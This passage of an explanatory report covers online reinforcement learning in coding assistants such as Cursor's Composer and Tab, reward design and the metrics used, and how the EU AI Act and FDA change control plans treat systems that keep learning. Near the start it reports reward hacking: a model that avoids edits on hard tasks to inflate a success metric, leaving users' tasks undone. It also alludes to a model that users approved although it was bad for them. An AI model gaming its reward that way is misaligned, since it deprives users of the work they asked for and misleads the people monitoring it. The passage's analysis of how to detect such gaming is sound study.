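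This is a better example of successful monitoring than the GPT-4o update, because the engineers were tracking a behaviour as well as the reward. Measuring only the quality of edits could have misled them. Suppose 90% of edits persist on 80 easy tasks and 40% persist on 20 hard ones, so 80% persist overall. If the model asks questions instead of editing on all the hard tasks, the share rises to 90%, even though its edits are no better. The company doesn't say whether it ran its A/B test before or after it corrected the reward.

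Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to detect with real users than in simulated tasks, because people who need working code object when they don't get it. This seems plausible for failures that developers can see, but it is less convincing for code with hidden faults, and OpenAI's users approved of a model that was bad for them. A company can also report only the hacks it has found.

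#### Suggestions that users accept

Cursor runs another live loop for Tab, which suggests a developer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

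0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of a suggestion's size and of possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Doing nothing is often the right response here, and it is deliberately given zero reward. Composer gained a similar advantage by avoiding an edit, but this left the user's task undone.

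The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions. That may be valuable, but the acceptance rate alone would make the model look much more useful than its predecessor.

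Neither Cursor post tests whether its loop converges. An A/B test compares two versions at one time. A score that rises steadily over many versions could come from learning, from users adapting to the assistant, or from both. To measure the loop, Cursor would need to keep a frozen reference over many updates.

### What the law asks of systems that keep learning

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. High-risk systems must also maintain appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle.

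*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, alongside outside changes such as a new X-ray machine. The duty in Article 15 is narrower because it concerns biased outputs. It is unclear whether the duty would cover a runaway loop whose predictions remain accurate.

According to the law firm Cooley, the high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. A bank's credit-scoring model can therefore fall under these rules, but video recommenders, coding assistants and general chatbots usually do not.

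Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to monitor them after release. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, they must systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, names systems that continue to learn as a reason for this monitoring.

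Most of these duties have no practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| General date of application of the AI Act | August 2, 2026 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template | Due by September 2, 2027 |
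| Article 15 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The online guide *Article 72* notes that the monitoring duty is in Chapter IX of the Act. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, so it doesn't delay that duty. But providers have to monitor compliance with requirements in Chapter III, so they have little to evaluate until those requirements apply. Other high-risk systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a system retrains every week, it may be hard to say when its small updates add up to a significant design change.

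The Digital Omnibus also allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems that are not high-risk, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. An operator could use such data to find out whether groups of users are diverging while the overall average stays steady. The provision explicitly creates no obligation to check for bias.

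#### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers obtain approval for future updates through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA published final guidance in December 2024, and National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to August 18, 2025.

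The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) states that a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application for each. This resembles certifying a range of models in advance.

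Neither the AI Act nor the FDA explicitly requires evidence that the loop is stable. The AI Act requires developers to reduce and mitigate feedback loops, but it doesn't limit their strength or require proof that retraining settles. The FDA seeks reasonable assurance that a device remains safe and effective, but its summary of what a plan should contain doesn't mention whether repeated updates converge. A manufacturer could include such evidence in its validation methods, and has good reason to if the device changes its own future data. If a plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a 1% loss of accuracy each time, 20 approved updates could reduce accuracy by 18%. Also comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline, provided that the test data still represented the patients.
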